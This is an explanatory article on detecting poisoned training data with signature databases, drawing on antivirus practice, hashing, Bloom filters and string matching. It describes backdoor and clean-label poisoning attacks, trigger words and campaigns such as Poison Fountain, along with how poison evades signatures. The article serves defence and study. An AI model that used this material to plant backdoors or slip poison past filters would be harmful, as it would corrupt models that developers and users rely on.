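# Signature-based detection of data poisoning: how it works, what it costs and what it misses

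## Data poisoning and antivirus signatures

Signature-based detection of data poisoning checks a machine learning model's training data before training begins. A scanner compares each item with a database of patterns from known attacks and flags any matches. Antivirus software has detected malicious programs this way for decades. For training data, the method is still mostly an idea. No well-known public database of poisoning patterns compares with those that antivirus companies maintain, so much of the evidence comes from antivirus practice and related data filters.

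In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. A poisoned sample is a single document, image, code snippet or record that the attacker has added or altered.

### How poisoned samples change a model

A machine learning model starts as a large set of adjustable numbers. A training program feeds it examples from a corpus (the collection of training data), measures how far the model's output is from the desired answer, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. For an image classifier, the desired answer is a label such as "dog". For a language model, it is the next fragment of text. After many such corrections, the classifier can tell dogs from fish, though no programmer wrote a rule for doing so. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies, points out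 that because a model learns how to decide from examples, anyone who can tamper with those examples can change how it decides.

The training program adjusts the model towards a poisoned sample exactly as it does towards any other. Attackers may not find it hard to get such a sample into a corpus. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) points out that developers typically train large language models on text from the public web. For later rounds of training, developers often buy data from outside contractors, and an attacker might become one of them. The US standards institute NIST (2025) adds in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that even an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use.

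Some attacks severely degrade the model's overall performance. Developers usually notice these because accuracy falls. A scanner is more useful against attacks that don't affect the model's performance on ordinary inputs.

One such attack plants a backdoor, which is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. As a harmless example, a chatbot might answer normally until a prompt contains the invented word "quillamp", and then reply with a soup recipe. In images, the trigger can be a small patch. NIST credits the first backdoor poisoning attack to Gu and colleagues, whose 2017 BadNets classifier gave the attacker's chosen label to any picture that contained the patch.

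*LoRA as Oracle* (2026) sets out the usual notation, in which the attacker poisons *M* of the *N* samples in a dataset, a fraction ε = *M*/*N*, with *M* far smaller than *N*. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs containing the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's label, and clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on unmodified inputs. The attacker wants both to be high. Ordinary testing can miss such a backdoor because the model performs well on unmodified inputs, and testers who do not know the trigger have no reason to include it in their tests.

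*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists several kinds of trigger: visual patterns in images and, in text, specific tokens (words or pieces of words), whole sentences and writing styles. A scanner can search for a word stored in its database, but not for a writing style, which has no fixed text to match.

Targeted poisoning needs no trigger. The attacker picks a particular input in advance and makes the model get it wrong without changing the input itself. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to junk a competitor's email. The retailer cannot add a trigger to the competitor's message, but may be able to get messages into the filter's training data by emailing people inside the organisation that uses it.

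The same researchers introduced the term "clean-label" for attacks in which every poisoned sample carries a correct label. Both backdoors and targeted attacks can be clean-label. In their main experiment, they retrained a classifier to tell dogs from fish, using 900 pictures of each plus one slightly altered picture. For example, they added an altered picture of a dog that a person would still label "dog", and the retrained model then mistook one chosen photograph of a fish for a dog. The attack worked in all 1,099 runs, each with a different target photograph. Accuracy on the other test pictures fell from 99.5% by only 0.2% on average.

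The conditions favoured the attacker, because Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer of the network, which had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training pictures (1,801). When they retrained every layer of a different, smaller network, they used 50 poisoned pictures and succeeded up to 60% of the time. Still, the experiment shows why checking labels is not enough. The attack may also be hard to detect with signatures. A scanner with a copy of the altered dog picture could recognise that file again, but the picture contains no visible patch that the next poisoned picture would have to share.

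### From a captured file to a database entry

An antivirus signature is a stored pattern from a known attack that a scanner can check for. To make signatures, antivirus companies first collect large numbers of samples from customers, competitors and their own monitoring of spam and other traffic. Zaddach and Graziano, researchers at Cisco's security group Talos, wrote in 2017 that Talos received about 1.5 million unique samples a day. Talos maintains ClamAV, a free antivirus program, and a scan with the existing ClamAV database filtered out most of these samples as already known. Talos ran the files that still needed analysis in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a program can do no damage, and classified each as malicious or not. It then used the malicious files to make new signatures.

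It is harder to confirm that a document is poisoned than that a program is malicious. A malicious program does its damage when it runs, so an analyst can run it and observe the result, but a poisoned document has an effect only on a model trained on it along with the rest of the corpus. Training a model to test one suspicious web page would be far too expensive, so anyone building a database of poisoning signatures needs another way to establish that a sample is poisoned.

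Once analysts have a malicious file, they must choose which part of it to store. A fingerprint of the whole file is the easiest option, but it usually matches only that file, so they look for a piece that several variants share. Zaddach and Graziano built a tool called BASS to automate this. It unpacks the files, translates their machine code into readable instructions and looks for functions that the samples have in common. It discards any function that also appears in a collection of clean programs, because malware authors use ordinary software libraries too. From the remaining functions, it extracts the longest series of bytes that all the samples contain in the same order, allowing for gaps.

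The tool worked badly on malware that inserts small, highly variable snippets into a host program, and on malware that has a few malicious functions among large amounts of harmless code. A poisoned document may well be similar, with a short planted passage in a page of ordinary text.

Symantec, another antivirus company, had worked on the same problem some years earlier. Griffin, Schneider and colleagues, in *Automatic Generation of String Signatures for Malware Detection*, describe a system called Hancock, which searched malicious programs for sequences of 48 bytes. Shorter sequences would have covered more malware but would also have matched more clean programs, and in their tests 48 was a good compromise. To estimate how likely a candidate was to occur in clean software, they trained a statistical model on a large collection of it. The model multiplies together the probability of each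 byte given the four bytes before it:

p(b₁ … b₄₈) = ∏ p(bᵢ | bᵢ₋₄ bᵢ₋₃ bᵢ₋₂ bᵢ₋₁)

Hancock rejected a candidate if this estimate exceeded a threshold. It also rejected sequences found in malicious files that otherwise had little in common, because such a sequence probably comes from a shared library that clean programs may also use.

Vendors then test the signatures against clean files. Griffin and colleagues report that Symantec regularly checked its signatures against several terabytes of clean programs and required them to flag fewer than 0.1% of those programs by mistake. ClamAV likewise tests each update for false alarms before publishing it. New updates usually appear once or twice a day, and a companion program, FreshClam, downloads them to users' machines. But according to ClamAV's *Malware and False Positive Report FAQ*, at least 48 hours usually pass between the submission of a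 sample and any change in the official database, even though automated systems handle most of the files. ClamAV (2025) also announced that it would retire old signatures that no longer matched current threats, and restore them if attackers revived the old malware.

A process that takes in material from strangers can itself be manipulated. The first known poisoning attack, which NIST dates to 2006, targeted a signature generator. Perdisci and colleagues created network traffic with fake regularities to mislead Polygraph, a system that automatically wrote signatures for computer worms. An automatic generator of poisoning signatures would face the same danger.

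### What an entry looks like

Most of ClamAV's entries are lines of text, according to Cisco's guide to writing custom ones. Three types account for much of the detection.

The simplest is a whole-file hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. The same bytes always produce the same value, and even a tiny change to the file produces, for practical purposes, a different one. ClamAV's *File hash signatures* gives this example:

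`48c4533230e1ae1c118c741c0db19dfb:17387:test.exe`

The long string is the hash, 17387 is the size of the file in bytes, and the last field is the name that appears when a file matches. According to the same page, the entry stops working as soon as one byte of the file changes, and hashes should not be used for text files or HTML, the format of web pages, because ClamAV preprocesses these before matching. Much training data is text that started out as HTML, and developers clean it up before training, so a hash of the original web page will not match the cleaned version.

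A byte pattern stores a fragment instead of the whole file. In the notation described in ClamAV's *Body-based Signature Content Format*, each byte appears as two hexadecimal characters, and wildcards stand for the parts that may vary. The wildcard `??` matches any single byte, and `*` matches any number of bytes. The fragment `6262[3-6]65` matches two letters b, then any three to six bytes, then a letter e. It matches "bb123e" but not "bb12e", which has only two bytes between the second b and the e.

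Logical signatures combine several patterns, up to 64 of them, under conditions such as AND and OR. One harmless example in ClamAV's *Logical signatures* comes down to this:

`0&1;414141;68656c6c6f::f`

Pattern 0 is the text "AAA" in hexadecimal. Pattern 1 is "hello", with a suffix that requires it to be a separate word. The expression `0&1` means that a file must contain both. Other conditions require a pattern to occur a certain number of times, or not at all. Analysts can therefore use patterns that would be too common on their own. Cisco Talos illustrates the format with an email worm that tried to find and disable several antivirus products. A program might mention one of those products for an innocent reason, but four attempts to disable them in the same script are much less likely to be innocent.

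### When a file matches, and how often the match is right

Antivirus users can safely see a match for themselves with the EICAR test file, a tiny program that researchers designed so that antivirus products would react to it as if it were a virus. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* requires the file to begin with a particular 68-character string, which includes the words `EICAR-STANDARD-ANTIVIRUS-TEST-FILE`, and to contain nothing else except optional blank space at the end, up to a total of 128 characters. An essay that quotes the whole string in its third paragraph does not qualify, because the file doesn't begin with the string and contains other text.

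The file contains no viral code. If someone runs it under the old operating system DOS, it prints a short message and stops. A scanner that flags it is therefore working correctly, even though it has found nothing dangerous. Any match shows only that the file contains the stored pattern. Whoever added the pattern to the database had already judged that it indicates an attack, and that judgement can be wrong.

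In formal terms, let *D* be the signature database, *s* a signature in it and *x* a sample from the training data. The detection rule is:

flag *x* if and only if at least one *s* in *D* matches *x*

The comparison works differently for each type of signature, but in every case one match is enough to flag a sample, and no other entry can overrule it. Adding a signature can therefore add correct or mistaken flags but never remove any. At worst, the database's false positive rate is the sum of the rates of its entries. If each of a million signatures wrongly flagged one clean document in a billion, the database could wrongly flag up to one in a thousand, which is why antivirus companies are so strict about each new entry. A novel attack, meaning one that matches no signature at the time of the scan, passes as if it were clean data.

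Three measures describe how well a detector does. Recall is the share of poisoned samples that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned. The false positive rate is the share of clean samples that it flags. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus of one million documents contains 1,000 poisoned ones and that a scan comes out as follows:

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
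|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 600 | 999 | 1,599 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 998,001 | 998,401 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. The false positive rate is 999 out of 999,000, or 0.1%, which is at Symantec's limit. Precision is 600 out of 1,599, or about 38%, so most of the flagged documents are clean. This is because there are so many clean documents that even 0.1% of them outnumber the poisoned documents caught. If only 100 documents were poisoned, precision would drop to about 6% at the same recall and false positive rate.

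The harm from a false positive depends on what happens to the flagged item. An antivirus program that wrongly removes a working program does real harm. A developer who wrongly drops 999 documents out of a million will probably never notice, unless they all come from one subject or one language. A missed sample can matter even when recall is high. In the dog-and-fish experiment, one picture was enough for the attack to work, so a scanner that removed 99 out of 100 such pictures might still have let the attack through. Recall also counts samples rather than attacks. A signature database's coverage is the share of all attacks, known and novel, that it catches, and a database can have excellent recall on a test set of old attacks but poor coverage.

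### Two other things called signatures

The word "signature" has two further uses in this field, and neither has to do with matching data against stored patterns.

"Spectral signatures" are statistical traces that poisoned samples leave in a trained model's internal representations, the lists of numbers the model converts each input into. To find these traces, a defender looks for samples whose representations stand out from the rest. This requires a trained model but no record of earlier attacks. NIST reports that this general kind of outlier detection has been effective for image-recognition networks. It also reports that filtering training data works better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of it, and less well against stealthy attacks.

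A digital signature proves cryptographically who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since. The guidance from the NSA and its partners recommends that developers sign the original version of a dataset and that anyone who later revises it sign the revision. This protects against tampering after the signing, but not against poison already in the data. A dataset scraped from the web can carry a valid signature and still contain a thousand poisoned pages. Antivirus software uses both digital signatures and malware signatures. The ClamAV team digitally signs the database files that contain its malware signatures, so that users can tell a genuine update from a forged one. According to ClamAV, people who write their own detection entries do not need to sign the files.

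## What a database of poisoning signatures can contain

A database of poisoning signatures could hold entries ranging from the hash of one file to a general rule about insecure code. A narrow entry rarely flags clean data, but a small change to the poison is enough to evade it. Broadening the entry makes it harder to evade, but it then flags more clean data.

### Hashes of whole files and datasets

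The narrowest kind of entry is the hash of a complete file, such as an archive of training examples found to contain poison. A developer who downloads a copy of the archive can compute its hash, find it in the database and reject the file without opening it. These hashes would probably come from the platforms that host datasets and the researchers who investigate them, since they have the exact files. The hash no longer matches once someone adds a row to the dataset, saves it in another format or merges it with other data. Developers routinely do these things, so this check could miss a poisoned dataset even if the attacker did nothing to disguise it.

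LAION, a German non-profit that publishes image datasets, has used hashes to identify unaltered pictures rather than poisoned ones. Its dataset LAION-5B contains captions and about 5.8 billion links to pictures on the web, but not the pictures themselves, so whoever controls a web address can change the picture there. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on this weakness by Carlini and colleagues, who found that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of a similar dataset for about $60 by buying expired domains that it still linked to.

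LAION (2024) explains in *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* that it responded to that research by computing hashes of the images in early 2023. Anyone who downloads the images later can reject those that no longer match. Because the hashes are a list of approved files, this check catches a swapped image even if nobody has seen the attack before. It also rejects images that a website has merely resized, and it misses poison that was already in the dataset when LAION computed the hashes.

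### Fingerprints of single samples

A fingerprint of a single document or picture still works after someone copies that sample into another dataset. Anyone who has confirmed that a sample is poisoned could supply its fingerprint. Like any hash, an exact fingerprint stops matching if the sample changes at all, but a scanner that accepts near matches can tolerate small changes.

The nearest large precedent is the cleaning of LAION-5B, which removed illegal images rather than poison. In December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the dataset included many hundreds of known instances of child sexual abuse material. LAION withdrew the dataset and asked for help from the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which collect hashes of such images.

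The two organisations supplied 16.2 million hashes, mostly of images but some of web addresses, and Thiel supplied another 3,114. LAION compared them with the hashes it had computed in 2023, so nobody had to open a suspected image. It removed 2,236 links, or 0.000038% of the dataset, and released the cleaned version in August 2024.

The Canadian list of 14 million hashes matched 1,129 links, and the British list matched 18. Thiel's much shorter list matched 1,714, some of which the other lists also matched. His list presumably matched more because it came from an investigation of this same dataset. A general database of poisoning signatures might likewise contain millions of entries and match very little in any one corpus.

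The lists could not identify images that the organisations had not catalogued by July 2024, and an exact image hash could not match a copy that someone had resized or saved again. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and estimates that more than half of the links were already dead, but the bound applies only to links to material on the lists.

Thiel also used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that recognises slightly altered copies, and classifiers for detecting new material. Together these methods found many new candidates, which outside organisations verified. Even so, the Stanford Internet Observatory, where Thiel worked, called its own count a "significant undercount". According to IT World Canada, its reasons included incomplete industry hash lists and images that had since disappeared from the web.

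LAION also removed about 65 million samples that a classifier had scored as very likely unsafe and a keyword filter had flagged. That is about 29,000 times as many as it removed using the hash lists, and most of the 65 million were probably legal.

A database of poisoning signatures would be harder to compile than these lists, because a trained analyst can usually recognise an illegal image by sight but not a poisoned sample. *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2020) points out that even with illegal images, people must label new material by hand before PhotoDNA can find it. *Do You See What I See?* (2022) adds that matching works best for content that people tend to share repeatedly. An attacker who can generate a new poisoned document for almost nothing has little reason to reuse an old one.

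However, some automatically generated material does repeat. Zhang and colleagues studied crawler tarpits, which feed an endless maze of generated pages to the programs that collect web text, to waste their time. They searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text in training corpora, for pages from a tarpit that a blogger had built. The archive had captured 179 pages, but these contained only 55 distinct documents, one of which appeared at 13 addresses. Fingerprints of those 55 documents would have matched all 179 pages.

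### Trigger strings and canary strings

An entry for a trigger string matches every document that contains the string, however much the rest of the text varies. In the earlier example of the soup-recipe chatbot, one entry for "quillamp" would flag all the documents the attacker wrote around that word. The trigger could come from researchers who publish a backdoor attack or from a developer who discovers a backdoor in a model. An attacker can evade the entry by choosing another trigger.

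The number of false positives depends on the string. Almost no ordinary page contains "quillamp", although a news report about the attack would. But one published attack that Zhang and colleagues examined uses the trigger "SUDO", and `sudo` is also a common command on Linux. An entry that ignored capitalization would flag many harmless tutorials. A logical signature with a second condition would reduce these false positives but give the attacker another thing to change.

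The filters developers use to remove low-quality data are a poor substitute for such entries. Zhang and colleagues ran poisoned samples from three published attacks, along with the clean originals, through several of these filters. The poisoned and clean versions passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of each other. One set was film reviews with a rare word as the trigger. Only a filter for unpredictable text removed more of the poisoned reviews than the clean ones, and the published pipelines do not include it. A string entry for the rare word would have flagged every poisoned review.

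The same kind of match works for canary strings, which are long random identifiers that publishers put in their own text so that developers can find it and leave it out of training. Their best-known use is in tests for AI models, because a model that has seen the questions and answers during training can get a misleadingly high score. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, includes a canary string in its files for this reason.

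A canary is a long random string that almost never appears by chance, so a match is strong evidence that the text came from the publisher or quotes the canary. The method fails if developers do not look for the string, or if someone copies a test question without it. Attackers have no reason to label their poison, but researchers who publish poisoned examples could add a canary to keep the examples out of other people's training data.

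### Addresses and domains

A source entry flags every document from a particular domain, or every document whose web address fits a pattern, whatever the document contains. It works only if the corpus records where each document came from. Organisations that track influence campaigns could supply such entries.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) traces the Pravda network, a group of sites that publish Russian propaganda, through Common Crawl. The archive contained 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. A developer with a list of the network's domains could remove all of these articles without judging their content, whether or not the publishers were writing for AI models. The list would miss any new domain until someone added it, and any article republished on another site.

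Source entries may also work where fingerprints fail, as with a campaign called Poison Fountain. In January 2026 Futurism reported that the project was asking website owners to hide links to corrupted training data in their pages so that AI companies' crawlers would collect it. The project's website stated, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from the project's feed in August 2026. The feed generates new text or code for every request, and 98.0% of the responses were unique. The researchers checked a sample of 322 by hand and found at least one defect, such as a made-up fact or broken logic, in 68.0% of them. They did not train a model on this material, so they did not measure how much damage it would do.

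The researchers then looked for distinctive strings that might identify the feed's output elsewhere. Every defect they had confirmed by hand appeared exactly once in the 2,000 documents, so an entry for it would match nothing else. The strings that recurred were ordinary, such as licence text and the names of real functions, so entries for them would flag clean code. The developer also announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026, so even a more general description of the output could soon be out of date.

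It is better to store the feed's address. Common Crawl captured 14 pages from the feed in the first half of 2026, all different, and one entry for the feed's domain would have covered them all. But website owners can also set up their own servers to fetch text from the feed and pass it to the crawler. The crawler then records the poison under the website's domain, and an entry for that domain would also remove the site's genuine pages.

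A plugin for the forum software Discourse delivers the text in this way. According to the plugin's page, *Discourse Poison Fountain*, it adds hidden links to the forum pages served to visitors who have not logged in. The links' addresses contain `/dpf/`, followed by random text and an identifier. A database could store that path as a pattern, which would match these links on any forum that uses the plugin as published without flagging the forum's real discussions.

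Forum owners can set the plugin to take its text from a different source. An entry based on Poison Fountain's own output would then miss the text, but an entry based on the path would still match. The path entry would fail if someone rewrote the plugin to use other addresses, and it does not cover websites that connect to the feed by other means. By default, the plugin also asks crawlers to avoid these pages, using `robots.txt`, a file in which websites list what crawlers should not collect. The path entry is therefore mainly useful for catching text collected by crawlers that ignore such requests.

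Someone still has to find the addresses, and Zhang and colleagues suggest looking in online communities, where people openly discuss these tools and disclose where they run. They started with eight such addresses and found 564 distinct documents of generated text from three of them in Common Crawl. The archive also held 4,353 documents from two websites belonging to the developer of another tarpit, Iocaine, but no post in their data had disclosed either site. A list based on those posts would have missed 88.5% of these documents. The gap may not matter much in this case, because at most 3.8% of Iocaine's output passed the text filters that the researchers tested.

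Domain entries are weakest when attackers place text on websites that belong to other people. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined comment sections, using simulations so as not to post anything on live sites. They found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 archived pages. When they replaced comments with their own text, 71.9% of the replacements survived the conversion of the web page to plain text. Of the pages that got this far, 5.5% also passed the remaining filters, which included blocklists of web addresses. The product of the three rates is the estimated share of all web pages on which such text could reach a training corpus:

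0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

For comparison, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent training corpus. A domain entry is of little use here, since blocking a newspaper because of one comment would also remove all its articles.

### Rules for insecure code

The broadest entries describe the structure of a piece of code, whatever names the programmer has chosen. They are meant for attacks that teach a coding assistant to suggest insecure code. In Python, for instance, a rule could look for web requests that skip the check on the server's identity:

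`requests.get(url, verify=False)`

Security companies and open-source projects already publish large collections of rules of this kind so that programmers can check their own code. Bandit, a free tool for Python, has a rule for the request above.

The rules find insecure code regardless of who wrote it or why. Programmers often turn off the identity check during testing or to save time, so most matches in public code probably have nothing to do with poisoning, and a match is weak evidence of an attack. A developer may still want to remove the matching code, since a model can also learn to write insecure code from honest mistakes. An attacker can avoid a rule by writing the same weakness in a form that the rule does not cover.

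Errors in a program's logic are harder to describe in a rule. Zhang and colleagues found defects in 66.5% of the Poison Fountain code samples they checked by hand. Yet 93.6% of the project's code passed the filters used for StarCoder2, a public coding model, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. In one example, the program swapped the handling of missing and present values. Every command was valid, so detecting the error would require knowing what the programmer was trying to do.

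The researchers tried to detect invented function names with a list of real names taken from half of a large collection of code. When they tested the list on the other half, it wrongly flagged 61.5% of the genuine names, because any real name missing from the list looked invented.

### What public catalogues hold so far

*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., March 2026), a review from Orange Innovation Poland, surveys public sources that defenders might use to build a database of threats to AI. One is the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which anyone can contribute to. The researchers counted 40 vulnerability entries in AVID, all from 2022 and 2023, and 10 reports of particular cases.

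AVID has a category for data poisoning, but its entries are descriptions for people to read. One report describes a model that classifies text as positive or negative, and whose classification of the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" changed with the country. The report is useful to read before using the model, but it does not give a scanner a pattern to look for in training data. The AI Incident Database is much larger, with 1,366 incidents by March 2026, but its entries also describe what went wrong and who was harmed.

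MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue from the US non-profit MITRE, describes the techniques that attackers use against AI systems, including data poisoning. A signature must give a yes or no answer for a particular sample, based on its contents or recorded source. A description such as "The attacker poisons the training data" covers what someone did and why, so it applies to a planted web page, an altered picture and a faulty program, even if they have no bytes in common. Krawczyk and colleagues suggest that security tools could use ATLAS to monitor for poisoning, but someone would first have to turn each technique into patterns that a program can check. Until then, ATLAS can help a developer decide where to look for attacks, but the scanner still needs signatures from other sources.

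The review does contain four hashes that a scanner could use today. They identify malicious model files from two repositories on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Krawczyk and colleagues took the hashes from investigations by the security company ReversingLabs. They consider public records of malicious models reliable in some cases but "very limited" in coverage.

These hashes identify files used in a different kind of attack. The files are in formats that can contain program code as well as the model's numbers, and the code can run as soon as someone loads the model. An attacker can add malicious code to a model trained only on clean data, and a model with a backdoor from poisoned data can come in a file that contains no program code. A match is therefore a reason not to open the file, but it gives no information about the model's training data. Even if the model did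 have a backdoor, the hash of its file would not match any of the documents that caused it.

Krawczyk and colleagues propose a database that would include signatures of malicious datasets. They mention "unusual dataset patterns" as one possible kind of entry, but leave defining and testing new indicators for AI to future research.

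## How data is matched against the database

The same word can be stored as entirely different bytes in a document and in a database entry, for example because a crawler compressed the document when saving it. A scanner therefore converts each document to a standard form before looking for matches. The search method depends on the kind of entry. A hash needs only a lookup, but to find slightly altered copies, someone must decide how similar a document has to be to count as a match.

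### One web page through a scanner

Suppose that the database contains the string "quillamp", the trigger from the earlier soup-recipe example, and that a crawler has saved a page with this line of HTML:

`<p>Ask about <b>Quill</b>amp   today.</p>`

The scanner first decodes the page. Crawlers usually store pages in compressed archives, where the letters of the word don't appear as plain text. *File Content Rules*, an entry in MITRE's D3FEND catalogue of defences, warns that simple signatures for raw content cannot match encoded or encrypted content. ClamAV recognises ZIP, gzip and many other formats so that it can scan the files inside. An older ClamAV manual advises analysts to write signatures for the decompressed file, because these are more likely to match the same content in a different kind of archive.

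The scanner must also know the character encoding, the system that turns letters into bytes. UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, stores "quillamp" in eight bytes. UTF-16 uses sixteen. In hexadecimal, the two versions look like this:

`71 75 69 6c 6c 61 6d 70`

`71 00 75 00 69 00 6c 00 6c 00 61 00 6d 00 70 00`

The same text is stored as different bytes in UTF-8 and UTF-16, so a search for one version will not find the other. A scanner can avoid the problem by converting all text to UTF-8. ClamAV also lets an analyst mark a pattern as "wide", which makes the scanner look for the version with a zero after each byte. This works for English but is not true UTF-16 support, according to ClamAV's documentation. Russian letters, for instance, have no zero byte in UTF-16.

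Next comes normalisation, which removes differences that the analyst considers unimportant. Here the scanner deletes the HTML tags, reduces each run of spaces to one and converts capitals to lower case:

`ask about quillamp today.`

The scanner then searches this text, finds "quillamp" at the eleventh character and flags the page. Finally, it writes a log entry. ClamAV's are short. In an example from its documentation, ClamAV checks one file against a database with one hash and prints `test.exe: test.exe FOUND`, followed by a summary with the number of signatures, the number of files and the time taken, 0.024 seconds. For a training corpus, the log should also let someone find the document again and check the decision. An invented entry might look like this:

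`page 48213 | Trigger.Quillamp | string | character 11 | database 2026-12-01`

### How normalisation decides what can match

Stored patterns must be normalised in the same way as the documents. ClamAV converts plain text and HTML to lower case before matching, but its patterns are case-sensitive by default. A pattern with a capital letter therefore cannot match the normalised text, even if the original page contained that string. A similar problem occurs in YARA, a tool that malware analysts use to write detection rules. *Hash module*, part of the YARA manual, states that YARA always produces hashes in lower case, so a rule containing the right hash in capitals never matches.

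To prevent such mistakes, every entry should record which form of the data it applies to. ClamAV does this with a number called the target type. Type 3 means normalised HTML, for example, and type 7 means normalised plain text.

More thorough normalisation lets one entry cover more versions of the same poison. In JavaScript programs, ClamAV replaces the names of local variables and functions with standard ones such as `n001`, so two copies of a program that differ only in these names become identical. A database of poisoned code could use the same method for other programming languages.

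Normalisation can also erase the feature that makes a sample recognisable. For instance, converting text to lower case makes the trigger "SUDO" from the earlier example identical to the Linux command `sudo`. Deleting all spaces can cause a similar problem. *Finding Similar Items*, a chapter of the textbook *Mining of Massive Datasets*, gives the example of a plane "ready for touch down" and a quarterback who "scored a touchdown". Without spaces, both sentences contain "touchdown". The chapter suggests replacing each run of spaces with a single space instead.

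A scanner could search both the original and the normalised text, which would take roughly twice as much computation. The original should be the text the model will train on, after the developer's own cleaning. If that cleaning converts everything to lower case, the model won't be trained on "SUDO" in capitals either.

### Exact hashes and Bloom filters

To check a document against a list of hashes, the scanner computes the document's hash and looks it up in a table. The hash determines where in the table to look, so a lookup takes about as long with a hundred million entries as with a thousand. The lookup finds only exact matches, so changing a single byte of a listed document prevents a match unless normalisation removes the change.

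ClamAV stores the file size next to each hash and recommends including it because this makes scanning much more efficient. A scanner can skip the hash comparison if no entry matches the file's size.

The table can take up a lot of memory. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so 100 million of them take 3.2 gigabytes, and a large corpus may need many machines that each hold a copy. A Bloom filter is a much smaller summary of the list that never misses a listed document but can wrongly flag an unlisted one.

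*Network Applications of Bloom Filters* (Broder and Mitzenmacher, 2004) explains how a Bloom filter works. The filter is a row of *m* bits, all 0 at the start. To add an entry, a program applies *k* different hash functions to it. Each function gives a position in the row, and the program sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check a document, the scanner applies the same functions and looks at the bits at the resulting positions. If any of those bits is 0, the document is not on the list. If all of them are 1, the document is probably on the list, but other entries may have set those bits.

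The chance of such a false positive follows from how full the row is. Adding *n* entries means setting a bit *kn* times. Each time, a particular bit escapes with probability 1 − 1/*m*, so it is still 0 at the end with probability (1 − 1/*m*)^*kn*, which is very close to e^(−*kn*/*m*). A clean document causes a false positive if all *k* of its bits are 1:

f ≈ (1 − e^(−*kn*/*m*))^*k*

Take 100 million entries, 800 million bits and six hash functions. The filter then occupies 100 megabytes, and *kn*/*m* is 0.75:

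f ≈ (1 − e^(−0.75))⁶ ≈ 0.528⁶ ≈ 0.022

The filter would flag about 2.2% of clean documents as possible matches. With twice as many bits and 11 hash functions, Broder and Mitzenmacher's figure is 0.0459%. In a corpus of a billion clean documents, the smaller filter would produce about 22 million false positives and the larger one 459,000. The scanner can then check the possible matches against the full list, which might be on a disk or another machine. This gives the same final results as using the full list from the start.

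Each additional hash function gives a clean document another chance to hit a 0, but also fills the row with 1s faster. The best number of functions is (*m*/*n*) × ln 2, or about 5.5 in the first example, which leaves half of the bits at 0. Kirsch and Mitzenmacher showed in *Building a Better Bloom Filter* that a program can compute two hash functions and combine them to imitate the rest, with essentially no increase in false positives when the filter is large.

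Removing an entry is harder than adding one because entries can share bits. If a database retires a signature, as ClamAV sometimes does, and the program resets that signature's bits to 0, the filter will miss any other entry that uses one of them. One solution is to rebuild the filter from the full list. Another is to replace each bit with a small counter that goes up when an entry is added and down when one is removed. Broder and Mitzenmacher report that four bits per counter are enough for most purposes, though this makes the filter four times as large.

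### Searching for many strings at once

A trigger string can appear anywhere in a document, so the scanner has to search the whole text. If it searches for each pattern separately, a database of a million patterns requires a million searches of every document.

Aho and Corasick (1975), in *Efficient String Matching*, found a way to search for all the patterns in a single pass. They wanted to speed up a library search program at Bell Laboratories, and antivirus software has the same problem. Their example uses the patterns "he", "she", "his" and "hers". The program first arranges them in a tree, in which patterns that begin with the same letters share a branch:

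```
start
├── h
│   ├── he   (found: he)
│   │   └── her
│   │       └── hers   (found: hers)
│   └── hi
│       └── his   (found: his)
└── s
    └── sh
        └── she   (found: she, he)
```

The program then adds a fallback from each point in the tree, to use when the next letter of the text does not continue the branch. The fallback leads to the longest ending of the letters matched so far that is also the beginning of a pattern. It leads from "she" to "he", from "sh" to "h", and from both "his" and "hers" to "s". All the other fallbacks lead to the start. Because "she" ends in "he", reaching "she" counts as finding both.

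Here is what happens when the scanner reads the sentence "His ushers sat.", which normalisation has converted to lower case:

| Next character | Place in the tree | Patterns found |
|---|---|---|
| h | h | |
| i | hi | |
| s | his | his |
| space | start | |
| u | start | |
| s | s | |
| h | sh | |
| e | she | she, he |
| r | her | |
| s | hers | hers |
| space | start | |
| s | s | |
| a, t and the full stop | start | |

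When the scanner reaches the "r" in "ushers", it has just matched "she", but no pattern begins with "sher". It falls back from "she" to "he" and continues to "her" without rereading the "h" and "e".

The scanner can never fall back more times than it reads characters, because each character moves it at most one level deeper into the tree and each fallback moves it up at least one level. Aho and Corasick prove that a text of *n* characters needs fewer than 2*n* moves in total, however many patterns the tree holds. The example has 15 characters and needs 21 moves, one for each character and six fallbacks.

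The scanner also needs time to report each match. This time is usually negligible, but with the patterns "a", "aa", "aaa" and so on, a long row of a's would produce many matches at every character. The total time is therefore proportional to the length of the text plus the number of matches. Building the tree takes time proportional to the combined length of the patterns, but the scanner can reuse the tree for the whole corpus.

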